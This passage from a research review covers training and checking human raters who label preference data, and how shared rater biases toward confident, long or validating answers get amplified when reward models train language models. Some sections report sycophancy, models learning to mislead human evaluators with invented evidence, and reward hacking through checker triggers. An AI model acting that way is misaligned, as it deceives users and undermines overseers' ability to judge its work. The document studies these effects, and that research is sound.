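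The training also has several components, which seem to have different effects. McCusker and Hauenstein (2017), in *Rater training*, separated them and used a more demanding control group than earlier studies. Repeated practice made ratings more accurate, and feedback on the practice increased the gain. Lessons about the standard increased agreement among raters but did not make them more accurate than the control group.

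Bernardin and Pence's experiment fits this finding. Besides error training, they tested a 45-minute session in which people defined the qualities of good performance and discussed examples, without practice or feedback. That group was more accurate than the error-trained group but no more accurate than untrained people. Athey and McIntyre, however, concluded in 1987 that the standards and examples alone explained the improvement in their study. McCusker and Hauenstein's result is more persuasive because their controls were tighter, although their participants also scored employees rather than choosing between two answers.

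In all this research, accuracy means closeness to a target, and the target itself can be wrong. Gorman and Rentsch (2009), in *Evaluating Frame-of-Reference Rater Training Effectiveness Using Performance Schema Accuracy*, found that training brought the ideas trainees used to judge performance closer to a reference version. Any bias in that reference would presumably pass to the trainees.

The method's inventors had a narrower purpose. Bernardin and Buckley proposed it in 1981 for raters with idiosyncratic standards, meaning those that differed from the organisation's norms. A bias that the whole organisation shares would be part of those norms. (Stamoulis tested whether idiosyncratic raters do in fact gain more from the training and did not find the expected difference.)

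### What training does for exam markers

Exam boards have trained markers for decades, and they can analyse the results with a statistical model that separates a marker's severity from their consistency. A severe marker gives lower marks than colleagues would for the same essays, while an inconsistent one is sometimes too harsh and sometimes too generous.

Cushing Weigle (1998), in *Using FACETS to model rater training effects*, studied 16 markers who were trained for an English placement test at the University of California, Los Angeles. They scored overlapping sets from a pool of 60 essays before and after the training. Most became more self-consistent, but the markers still differed significantly in severity, so training seems to have made individual markers steadier without giving them a common standard.

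Eckes cites several studies in which markers differed in severity even after training, and one in which differences between groups of markers persisted over three years. But in *Re-training writing raters online*, a 2007 comparison, both online and face-to-face retraining brought markers closer together in severity. Elder, Knoch and colleagues reported good results from training in 2005, then found two years later that individual markers varied considerably in how receptive they were to it.

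Harsh and generous markers partly cancel each other out, so a difference in severity is not a shared bias. The exam studies therefore show that training can leave a stable personal habit in place, but they provide little evidence about habits that all markers share. Cushing Weigle's study is more relevant, because its inexperienced markers as a group were harsher than the experienced ones before training and differed less from them afterwards. A tendency the novices shared had changed, but all 16 markers received the training, so practice at marking essays could have caused the change.

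Severity matters less in preference annotation, since a strict rater and a lenient one may still choose the same answer. The closer equivalent is how much weight a rater gives each quality. For example, one rater may consistently let warmth excuse a factual slip, while another never does. Training could make both more predictable without changing either view. They would then be more consistent with their own earlier choices on repeat items but would still disagree with each other.

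### Experiments with labelling tasks

Labelling experiments are closer to preference work, although most ask people to judge one text at a time. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied tweets in African American English, a dialect whose ordinary expressions can sound rude to people who don't speak it. They told some crowd workers each tweet's likely dialect, and asked others to consider the author's likely race as well. Both groups were significantly less likely to call the tweets offensive than workers who saw only the text.

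This was a shift in a shared tendency, which hiring more workers would not have produced. The missing information appeared beside each tweet, so workers did not have to learn a skill, and the experiment gives no reason to expect the effect to outlast the prompt. The workers changed their answers in the expected direction, as Bernardin and Pence's trainees did. But offensiveness has no answer key, so fewer "offensive" labels could mean that workers understood the dialect better or that they had guessed which answer the researchers wanted.

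Reminders can also reduce bias from workers' own opinions. In *Understanding and Mitigating Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments* (2019), Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju asked crowd workers whether statements on controversial topics were neutral or biased. Workers with strong views on a topic gave biased labels, and experienced workers were no better at setting their opinions aside. Making workers aware of the problem reduced it. Opposing opinions partly cancel out in a balanced pool of workers. If the pool leans one way, the bias is shared and averaging the labels would preserve it, but a reminder could correct it.

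Awareness is not enough when people have no reliable sign to look for. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked people to tell human writing from text by GPT-3, a language model released in 2020. Without training, people did no better than chance. Training with detailed instructions, annotated examples or pairs of human and machine texts raised accuracy to 55% at best, and the improvement was not significant across stories, news and recipes. People often gave contradictory reasons for their judgements, and could take the same feature as a sign of either a human or a machine author.

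The training in that study was brief, and longer practice might have achieved more. But the result suggests that warning raters about invented references may not help unless they also learn a routine for checking references.

Instructions can also create a shared bias. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) examined 14 datasets for testing language understanding, whose items crowd workers had written. The examples in the instructions often followed recognisable patterns, and the workers reproduced those patterns in their items. People have more opportunity to copy when writing items than when choosing between two answers. Still, if every worked example in a preference guideline favours the answer with numbered steps, raters could reasonably conclude that the team wants numbered steps.

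### Removing an error or teaching a convention

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to train people who give preference labels, and it raises the question of what counts as an improvement. A learning algorithm has to assume some rule by which people choose. If people use a different rule, the algorithm will infer the wrong preferences from their labels. The researchers tried to change how people choose rather than change the algorithm.

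They compared two rules that can conflict. Suppose people watch two short clips of a van in a simple delivery game. In the first clip, the van picks up a coin but drives into a dead end. In the second, it picks up no coins but takes the best route to its destination. Someone who adds up the rewards earned during each clip prefers the first, while someone who judges how far each move fell short of the best available one prefers the second. Neither person has misread the clips, and both may want the same thing from the van.

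Teaching people a particular rule brought their choices significantly closer to it. Showing them the quantities the rule uses also had an effect, as did changing the wording of the question. The researchers aimed to change how people expressed their preferences, not the preferences themselves. In that sense, the training removed a real error, the mismatch between what a label meant to the person and how the algorithm interpreted it.

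But the training could succeed with either rule, so its success doesn't show that the chosen rule is right. The game has a known scoring system, which lets researchers check whether the labels lead an algorithm to the correct goal. Open-ended chatbot answers have no such scoring system. A team that trains raters to put accuracy above warmth can show that the raters now do this, but it has to justify that priority separately.

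### When training reduces a shared bias

The strongest evidence that training can change a shared bias is still the managers' workshop, which differed usefully from ordinary error training. The trainers named a specific bias and showed someone committing it, and trainees then found out how much it affected their own ratings. Bernardin and Pence's error training also named the errors, but trainees could satisfy it by changing their scores without looking harder at the work.

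General feedback on accuracy is less informative. In the forecasting tournament, a poor Brier score could have come from bias, noise or a lack of information, so forecasters could not tell from the score alone that they expected too much change. Similarly, a rater who learns only that they got 80% of practice items right can't tell what kind of mistakes they made. It would help more to know that in 15 of their 20 mistakes, they chose a long answer they should have rejected.

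To give that feedback, a team needs a balanced set of practice items with trustworthy labels, which takes work to prepare. Attali (2020), in *Effect of Immediate Elaborated Feedback on Rater Accuracy*, notes that this is why exam markers rarely receive immediate feedback, and proposes selecting suitable responses automatically.

Training on one kind of judgement may not carry over to another. In *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats*, raters benefited most when their training matched the rating format they would use. Raters who practise scoring single answers may therefore need separate practice before they compare pairs.

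It is also unclear how long the benefits last. Latham and colleagues tested their managers after six months, which is longer than many annotation projects, and the workshop group still showed no significant bias, but this was one small experiment. Five of the six early frame-of-reference studies that Stamoulis reviews trained undergraduates, mostly in sessions of 30 to 90 minutes. Preference raters may work for months on answers from models that keep changing, so training on how one model pads its answers may help little once a newer model pads them differently.

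## Whether checks can detect an error that most raters share

A team can train raters out of a shared habit only after noticing it, and most teams rely on their quality checks to find problems. Those checks compare a rater's label with the rater's own earlier label, colleagues' labels or an answer key. If the same habit affects both the rater's label and the one it is compared with, the rater passes the check.

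### Biases measured in current preference data

Flattery is the shared rater error that researchers have looked for most. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that people in existing preference data were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. That could be a bias, but it could also mean that users are often right.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two explanations. They collected 41,783 examples in which the user made a claim. An AI grader judged whether the claim was valid and placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On 299 test items, the grader matched the majority view of three of the researchers 92% of the time.

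The examples came from three datasets. HH-RLHF comes from Anthropic's early assistant project. Chatbot Arena comes from a public website where visitors vote on answers from two models. Community Alignment accompanies the five-country survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more validating | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
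| Both equally validating | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less validating | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap (more minus less) | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap when the user makes a valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap when the user makes an invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in every dataset. Excluding ties, the more validating answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Its advantage was often largest where agreement was appropriate, which weakens the idea that raters simply like flattery. The clear exception is Chatbot Arena, where voters strongly favoured validation of moral claims that the grader considered invalid. Voters there are usually judging answers to their own questions, so they may prefer the answer that supports them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues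 similarly suggest that raters have a different role in each project.

Length has an effect of about the same size. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an analysis in which an AI annotator following a rule to prefer longer answers reproduced 57.1% of human labels in Chatbot Arena and 57.7% in PRISM, another collection of human preferences. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also describes the length bias as consistent but modest, and reports that polite phrases were almost equally common in chosen and rejected answers.

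Formatting can matter more than jargon. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 examples from the Skywork collection. When only one of the two answers used a list or similar structure, that answer won 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%.

These percentages don't show how much of the preference is a mistake, because a longer or better organised answer may be more useful. They also don't show how the preference is spread among raters. A figure of 57% could mean that every rater leans slightly towards long answers, or that 14% always choose the longer answer and the rest ignore length.

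Raters may also share a bias toward confident wording. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing chatbots, warns that users may favour more confident answers even when the information is of similar quality. This warning is not a measured result, so the rater in the following example is hypothetical.

### A rater who always picks the confident answer

Suppose a project has 1,000 pairs in which one answer is factually better. In 700 pairs, the better answer also sounds more confident. In the other 300, the better answer hedges and the worse one sounds confident. A biased rater always picks the confident answer, and so is right on 70% of pairs. A careful rater reads both answers and is right on 90% of pairs of either type, with errors that vary randomly from one occasion to the next.

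On repeat items, the biased rater matches their own earlier choice 100% of the time. The careful rater does so only 82% of the time, because a slip on either occasion can cause a mismatch. A team that dismissed its least consistent raters would therefore dismiss the careful rater and keep the biased one.

Whether agreement monitoring can detect a biased rater depends on how many colleagues share the bias. The biased rater always picks the more confident answer, and the careful rater picks it on 66% of pairs, so the two agree on 66% of pairs. If 20% of colleagues share the bias and the rest are careful, the biased rater matches a random colleague 73% of the time and the careful rater does so 79% of the time. If 80% share it, the biased rater matches 93% of the time and the careful rater 69%, so removing raters with low agreement would remove the careful minority.

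The project's average agreement is also misleading. It is 82% when every rater is careful, falls to about 77% when a third of them share the habit, returns to 82% when 64% do, and then rises to 100% when all of them do.

Two projects can therefore report the same 82% agreement and the same kappa of 0.64 but produce very different labels. A majority vote of nine raters is almost always right in a project where everyone is careful, but if 64% of raters always pick the confident answer, the vote is wrong on about 87% of the 300 pairs in which that answer is worse.

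### Why patterned errors matter more than noise

Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), simulated how two types of labelling error affect a learning algorithm. They generated 3,000 items with known correct labels, chosen from five options, and then corrupted the labels either at random or by overusing one option. They trained a neural network on 2,000 items and scored it on the other 1,000 against both the corrupted labels and the correct ones.

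When the errors were random, the network scored higher against the correct labels than against the corrupted ones, because the errors had no pattern to learn. When the corrupted labels overused one option, the network learned to overuse it too, and if kappa was low, its score against those labels was higher than its real accuracy. A team without correct labels sees only the inflated score, so it may not realise that anything is wrong.

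The kappa below which the score was inflated depended on how strongly an item's features predicted its correct label. When the relationship was very strong, inflation occurred only below about 0.55, but when it was weak, inflation could occur even above 0.8, a level many researchers in the field treated as a guarantee of good data. These thresholds don't apply to preference labels, because preference labels have fewer options and far more complicated items. The same danger exists, though, since a reward model also learns whatever patterns its labels contain.

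Reidsma and Carletta recommend looking for patterns in the items on which two raters disagree, by testing whether the raters' labels on those items are related. The test needs adapting when there are only two options, because raters who disagree then always give opposite labels. A preference team could instead count how often each rater picked the more confident answer when the two disagreed. Two careful raters would each pick it about half the time, while a biased rater paired with a careful one would pick it every time.

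Examining disagreements between raters can reveal a habit of picking the more confident answer only if some raters lack that habit. If every rater always picks the more confident answer, the team has no disagreements to examine.

### Gold questions chosen by a reward model

Gold questions should be better than agreement checks at detecting an error that most raters share, because they compare raters' answers with a key instead of with each other. But Liu, Cai and colleagues' method of picking the pairs on which a reward model is most certain can exclude the pairs needed to detect the error.

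Suppose the better answer in every pair should score 2 points higher than the other, but the reward model has learned from earlier labels to add 1 point for sounding confident. The better answer then leads by 3 points when it sounds confident and by 1 point when it hedges. By the measure that Liu, Cai and colleagues use, the model's certainty is 0.45 for pairs with a 3-point lead and 0.23 for pairs with a 1-point lead. A gold set taken from the top of the list therefore contains only pairs in which the confident answer is better. The biased rater scores 100% on this set and the careful rater 90%.

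The answer key can also be wrong. If an extreme difference in tone adds 6 points to the confident but worse answer in one pair, the model puts that answer 4 points ahead. The model's certainty is 0.48, so this pair ranks above the ordinary ones, and a careful rater who answers correctly fails the check. Experts who review the list could remove such a pair, but they can't restore the misleading pairs that never reached them.

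Real reward models have biases of this type. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four models trained on the Skywork collection, using pairs that differed mainly in one feature, such as jargon or vagueness. The models' choices conflicted with the majority vote of three people on about 40% of pairs overall, and on more than half of those testing jargon or vagueness. One of the four appears to be the model that Liu, Cai and colleagues used to find gold questions. Conflicts may be rarer on the pairs where a model is most certain, but a team can't assume they disappear.

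### When the mix of gold questions teaches a shortcut

A gold set can create a bias even if every answer in the key is correct. In *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* (Le, Edmonds and colleagues, 2010), workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged whether products matched a search. They first had to pass 20 training questions. Every 20 ordinary results then came with five more questions with known answers. Workers who got one wrong saw the right answer and the reason for it, and those with poor accuracy could not continue.

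The researchers randomly assigned 255 workers to five versions of the task, which differed only in the mix of training questions. In one version, 8% of the training answers were "not matching", and in another 84% were. The ordinary results were the same in every version, and about 83% of them were "not matching". The share of "not matching" results that workers correctly identified rose steadily across the five versions, from 70% to 83%.

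A mix that resembled the real results produced the most accurate individuals, but not the most accurate votes.

| Training answers that were "not matching" | Average worker's accuracy | Accuracy of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 47% (the most even mix) | 74.9% | 87.7% |
| 84% (close to the real results) | 79.0% | 85% |

Voting added about 13 points with the even mix but only 6 with the skewed one, likely because workers given the skewed mix learned to expect the common answer, so more of them missed the same exceptions. Always answering "not matching" would have scored 82.7%, only about 2 points below the 85%.

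The evidence is limited because only 17 to 37 workers passed the training in each version, the two vote accuracies differ by less than three points, and the mixes also varied in how many "off topic" answers they contained. Still, the lesson for preference work is that raters can learn to pick the confident answer without reading if it wins every gold question and they see their results.

### When an expert's key helps

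Gold questions labeled by an expert can expose a shared preference for confident answers if the expert doesn't have the same preference and the more confident answer is worse in some of the pairs. Suppose an expert correctly labels 50 randomly chosen pairs, on which a biased rater averages 70% and a careful rater 90%. With a pass mark of 70%, the biased rater has a 57% chance of passing. Raising the mark to 80% cuts that chance to 8%, while the careful rater still passes 99% of the time.

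If confident wording fools the expert on half of the pairs where it is misleading, the key is wrong on 15% of all pairs. The biased rater then scores 85% and the careful rater 78%. In this example, the biased rater scores higher than the careful one whenever the expert gets more than about 37% of the misleading pairs wrong.

| Check | Rater who always picks the confident answer | Careful rater |
|---|---|---|
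| True accuracy | 70% | 90% |
| Repeat items | 100% | 82% |
| Agreement, if 20% of colleagues share the habit | 73% | 79% |
| Agreement, if 80% of colleagues share the habit | 93% | 69% |
| Gold chosen by a reward model's certainty | 100% | 90% |
| Random pairs, key from an unbiased expert | 70% | 90% |
| Random pairs, key from an expert fooled half the time | 85% | 78% |

Professional experience may not protect experts from such cues. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 lawyers with a median of ten years in practice to judge AI answers to realistic legal tasks. An AI model had been instructed to write excellent, good or intermediate answers. The better answers were nearly always longer.

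In a follow-up, 12 of the lawyers judged 300 pairs again. The excellent answer in each pair stayed the same, but the researchers had the AI model write a new version of the weaker one that was longer than the excellent one. The lawyers chose the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% originally. The size of the drop is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 11 to 41 percentage points.

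Yang and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove a bias. The longer replacements may have contained more useful analysis, and thoroughness is part of quality in legal work. But if lawyers like these wrote an answer key, a rater could do well on it by always choosing the longer answer.

### Biases that may come from working conditions

Some shared biases could come and go with working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that stressful conditions shift what raters reward, so the same person might judge differently after a period of strain. Most research on rater differences concerns stable traits such as background or beliefs. Such a shift could occur if vendors move workers between moderating disturbing content and comparing AI answers. Many raters could then shift in the same direction at the same time, and agreement checks would not reveal it.

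Repeat items might detect a change in a rater's preferences, but only if the item appears once before the change and once after. A rater who starts to favour warmer answers under stress would make the same choices on items repeated within the same week, but contradict some of their earlier choices on items repeated a month later. A team that looked only at the consistency score would probably blame carelessness. It would learn more by checking whether the changed choices all moved towards warmer answers.

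This is still a hypothesis without data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose five testable predictions and a pilot study, but acknowledge that some of the predictions can't be tested without proprietary records. Public datasets rarely include what a rater saw earlier, how long they had worked or whether they had taken a break. The proposed audit of text from publicly available models could reveal a suspicious style, but would not by itself show that raters' stress had caused it.

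### Gold pairs built to expose one bias

A team that suspects a particular bias can build gold pairs to test for it. For the Apollo 11 question, it could write one answer that correctly names Buzz Aldrin as the second person on the Moon and another that names Michael Collins. It would then write a confident and a hesitant version of each, keeping everything else the same, including length.

One comparison pairs the confident Aldrin answer with the hesitant Collins answer, to test whether raters choose correctly when the correct answer, Aldrin, sounds more confident. A second comparison swaps the tones to test whether they still choose Aldrin when the Collins answer sounds more confident. The answer key comes from the historical record, so it can't inherit bias from a reward model or majority vote.

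Suppose the team makes ten pairs of each type on different topics. The biased rater gets all ten right when tone helps and none when it misleads, while the careful rater gets about nine right in each set. The team should report the two scores separately, because the biased rater's total of 50% is the same as the expected total of someone who flips a coin, and the two people need different help.

As with practice items, the set needs both types in equal numbers, so that raters can't pass by always choosing the hesitant answer.

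To find a shared bias, the team also needs to average the results over all its raters. Ten answers are too few to tell whether one person leans slightly towards confident answers or was unlucky. If the whole group scores 95% when a confident tone favours the right answer and 60% when it favours the wrong one, the bias is clear, even though few individuals would fail a normal gold test. The team should use many different topics, so that a few odd pairs don't decide the result.

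The team can also ask raters to compare confident and hesitant versions of a response that contain the same facts. Such a pair has no correct answer, so the team can't use it to fail an individual rater. But the share of raters who pick the confident version, say 80%, measures how much the group likes confidence when nothing else differs.

All of these designs work only if the team suspects the right feature. If it suspects none, it can check a random sample of ordinary pairs against outside sources and look for what the wrong choices have in common. In the earlier example, if every rater had the habit, a sample of 200 pairs would contain about 60 errors, and raters would have chosen the more confident answer in all of them. This takes far more expert time than checking a few dozen gold questions, and it works only for faults that someone can verify.

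The experiment with lawyers gives the best evidence that reversing a feature can expose reliance on it. In the original pairs, a rater who always chose the longer answer would have picked the higher-quality one 99.3% of the time, compared with 66.9% for the lawyers. If those pairs had been used as gold questions, that rater would have ranked far above the average lawyer, but on the reversed pairs the same rater would have scored zero. The experiment's weakness is that its answer key rests on the instructions given to the AI model rather than on an independent check of the legal work.

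The pairs used by Bharadwaj and colleagues come closer to isolating a single feature. A language model rewrote each answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites, so that any general effect of rewriting would apply to both. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

People chose the flattering version only about half the time, and their preference for jargon was weaker than in the ordinary training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that a feature may be easier to notice when little else differs. If so, pairs built to test for a bias could underestimate its effect in normal work, where the feature is mixed in with many others. To reduce this risk, a team could hide the pairs among ordinary items and keep the differences in tone or length realistic.

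Neither group of researchers used its pairs to screen or train raters. Their experiments support using built pairs to measure reliance on a feature, but leave open whether adding such pairs to a project's gold set would make the remaining labels more accurate.

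## What shared bias does once a model is trained on the labels

If a survey finds that 60% of people prefer an answer when the true figure is 55%, the error stays at five points. When the 60% comes from preference labels, training pushes the language model towards the favoured answer. A small shared bias can cause a large change in behaviour because the model can improve its score by moving in the direction of the bias. Random errors mainly shrink the gaps between scores, as in the earlier coin-flip example.

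### How training amplifies a preference for agreement

Flattery is the case with the clearest theory. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes a model more likely to endorse a user's false belief:

change in agreement = Cov(A, exp(βr)) / average of exp(βr)

A is 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it, and r is the answer's reward. β measures how much weight training gives to reward relative to keeping the model close to its starting point. The covariance and the average are both taken over the starting model's answers. Agreement therefore increases exactly when exp(βr) is higher on average for answers that endorse the belief than for answers that correct it.

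Suppose a user insists that Michael Collins walked on the Moon. The starting model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user 80%. Raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons, which gives it a reward 0.41 higher. With β = 1 and the correction's reward set to zero, exp(βr) is 1.5 for agreement and 1 for correction, and its average is 1.1. The covariance between agreement and exp(βr) is 0.2 × 0.8 × (1.5 − 1) = 0.08, so agreement rises by 0.08 / 1.1, or about 7 points, from 20% to about 27%.

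| Labels | Agreement at β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% favour agreement | 20% | 27% | 65% | 94% |
| 60% favour correction | 20% | 14% | 3% | 0.4% |
| As above, with a fifth of labels replaced by coin flips | 20% | 15% | 5% | 1% |

The coin flips slow the improvement slightly, while the bias reverses it. Coin flips also dilute a bias. If they replaced a fifth of the labels in the first row, agreement at β = 10 would be 86% instead of 94%. A check that removed only the coin flips would therefore make this model flatter users more.

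The effect also depends on the starting model. If it never endorses the false claim, training has nothing to amplify, but if it does so 1% of the time, training on the biased labels raises that to 37% at β = 10. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves more generally that a reward error can be harmful, harmless or helpful, depending partly on the starting model.

Counting how often raters favour agreement can give the wrong forecast of whether training will increase it. Suppose 60% of raters favour agreement on nine pairs out of ten, but 98% favour correction on the tenth, where the false claim is glaring. Agreement wins 54% of all labels, but the reward gap on the tenth pair is so large that the average gap slightly favours correction. Gentle training would therefore reduce agreement. Stronger training depends most on the highest scores, so a few agreeing answers with very high rewards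 can cause it to increase agreement instead.

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions that included a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt, they scored 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, agreement rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average reward and fell on the others. This supports the predicted direction, although the reward models may favour agreement partly because they fail to recognise the correct answer, and not only because raters were biased.

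The amplification can be modest in practice. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak preference for validating answers in human data. They also trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, against an AI judge, choosing values such as supportiveness and empathy that were likely to make the judge favour agreement. After 1,000 training steps, rubrics that emphasised these values produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than rubrics that suppressed them.

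Instead of changing the labels, a developer could subtract a penalty from the scores of answers that agree with false claims. In the Collins example, a penalty of 0.41 would hold agreement at 20%. But the developer needs software that reliably detects this agreement, and training may also favor answers that the software misjudges.

### What noise costs

Experiments show that noise does more harm than shrinking the gaps, which a developer could offset by training harder. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, trained a small model to summarise posts and hold conversations, using labels from a larger reward model that they treated as the truth. They corrupted varying shares of the labels and measured how often the trained model's answers beat the original model's. Below 30% noise, ten extra points of noise lowered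 the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, they lowered it by 20 to 30 points, though training still helped at 45% noise.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the amount of noise matters, but not its type. The three types they tested were all random error, so the experiment gives no reason to think that a shared bias is as mild as random error.

Later studies disagree about how much moderate noise matters, partly because they measure different things. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that reward models' benchmark scores changed little when 25% of labels were corrupted at random. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) found that reversing 10% of labels lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 points, a drop few audits would detect. But the average gap between the scores of better and worse answers halved once about 16% of labels were wrong for a smaller model and 33% for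 a larger one. Accuracy measures only which answer scores higher, so it can change little while the gap shrinks.

Noise can also strengthen a bias. As Wu reversed more labels, the correlation between the reward model's scores and answer length rose from 0.16 on clean data to 0.39 when half the labels were wrong. A reward model that learns little about quality apparently relies more on surface features. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that selecting answers by reward backfired more when 25% of the reward model's training labels were random noise. Attention checks and repeat items are therefore worth having even if they don't change raters' shared biases, because a reward model trained on cleaner labels should rely less on length.

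Research on training with automatic checkers, which mark each answer right or wrong, separates the two kinds of error more clearly. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) subtract the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts from the share of right answers it accepts. They predict that any positive difference leads to the same final accuracy, with noise only slowing training, and that a negative difference makes the model worse. In their experiments on programming tasks, the effect of training reversed at zero, as predicted. However, *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of wrong labels, with measurable losses when 20% to 30% were wrong.

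*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies and explains much of the conflict by the kind of error involved. Random errors mostly slow learning, although they lower final accuracy if the developer has a fixed training budget. Errors that a model can learn to trigger are far more dangerous. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions, and their model still reached 72% accuracy, compared with 76% on clean rewards. Egashira and colleagues had a checker wrongly reward answers containing the word "python", and accuracy on simple arithmetic tasks fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When another trigger worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it.

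That last result is encouraging for rater training, because a team may not have to eliminate a shared bias to stop a model from exploiting it. It may be enough for raters to usually reward the better answer. However, the evidence comes from programs with planted faults, which have a cleaner trigger than human biases do.

### Evaluators who approved more wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this process could make human judgement worse. People judged answers a model gave before and after it was trained with human feedback or an imitation of it. In the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right, while the model argued for one of them. In the programming task, ten students with experience in the programming language had ten minutes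 to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests.

The researchers gave evaluators practice items and paid them $3 for each correct judgement and $1.50 for each wrong one. The evaluators did not know which version of the model had produced an answer.

| Task and source of reward | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
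| Reading, earlier judgements of similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, votes from Chatbot Arena | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, a program's two simplest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After training, evaluators approved more of the models' answers, but the answers were hardly more accurate. Readers used the full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the change. Wrong arguments had become more consistent, and invented evidence more believable. Wrong programs were harder to read and more often passed the few tests evaluators wrote.

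In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute how much this shows about ordinary training. They found that the training code had cut the stories so short that about 87% of examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model was never given the story. Training therefore had almost no way to reward an argument for being right rather than just sounding right. In the programming task, the training code also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

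The critics repeated the reading experiment with Chatbot Arena rewards, a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the gain came from access to the full stories. They did not rerun the other two experiments or repeat the human evaluation, so it is unknown whether people would still have approved more of the remaining wrong answers.

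Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had deliberately limited the reward model's information. That limit makes the 2024 result a poor estimate of what normal training does. But the human errors were real, and the result still applies to the narrower case where nobody supplying the reward can check the facts. Preference raters are close to that case when they have 15 minutes to judge a long answer on an unfamiliar subject.

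Later work on automatic checkers supports the same conclusion. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a checker without an answer key rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. This shows that a checker's error rate depends on which model wrote the answers. The study compared fixed sets of answers, so it doesn't show that training caused the lower rejection rate.

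### Why training material and gold questions age

Teams write practice items and gold questions about mistakes they have already noticed. Once raters reliably reject those mistakes, training the model on their labels makes the mistakes rare. The mistakes that raters still miss remain, and become more common if they help an answer win. Rad and colleagues compare training to natural selection, since kinds of answer with above-average scores spread at the expense of the rest. This can happen without the model intending to fool anyone.

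Suppose 90% of a model's answers are accurate, 5% name the wrong astronaut and 5% contain an invented but plausible quotation. After a calibration session, raters prefer an accurate answer to one with the wrong astronaut 90% of the time, but to one with an invented quotation only 40% of the time, because quotations look authoritative. Under the formula above with β = 5, the astronaut errors almost disappear, but invented quotations grow to 30% of answers, which triples the total error rate.

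Raters would still score 90% on a gold set about astronauts, so it would not reveal the problem. Their accuracy on comparisons between an accurate answer and a faulty one would have fallen from 65%, when the two faults were equally common, to 40%. The drop comes from a change in the answers, not from raters becoming less careful or forgetting the guidelines, so a warning about effort would not address the cause.

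The fixed comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues used to detect drift also can't show whether unchanged raters can still judge the current model, because the old answers in those comparisons are deliberately left unchanged. The team needs current answers to test this.

### Refreshing the gold set

The obvious remedy is to draw new gold questions from the model's current answers. Experts check a sample, write keys for the answers with clear faults, and use those answers as practice items and gold pairs. In the example, an expert who looks up the quotations would find the invented ones, and raters could learn to do the same. Training would then favour whichever error raters miss next, so the team has to repeat the process after each round.

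A random sample of a model's current answers can miss the errors that the next round of training will spread, because those errors may still be rare. If an error affects 3% of answers, a sample of 30 has a 40% chance of containing no example of it. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with an AI judge that favored answers agreeing with the user. The starting model endorsed the user's mistake on 3.1% of trivia questions, and training with the judge would have raised that to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the model's typical answers left the figure above 33%, because nearly all of those answers were already right.

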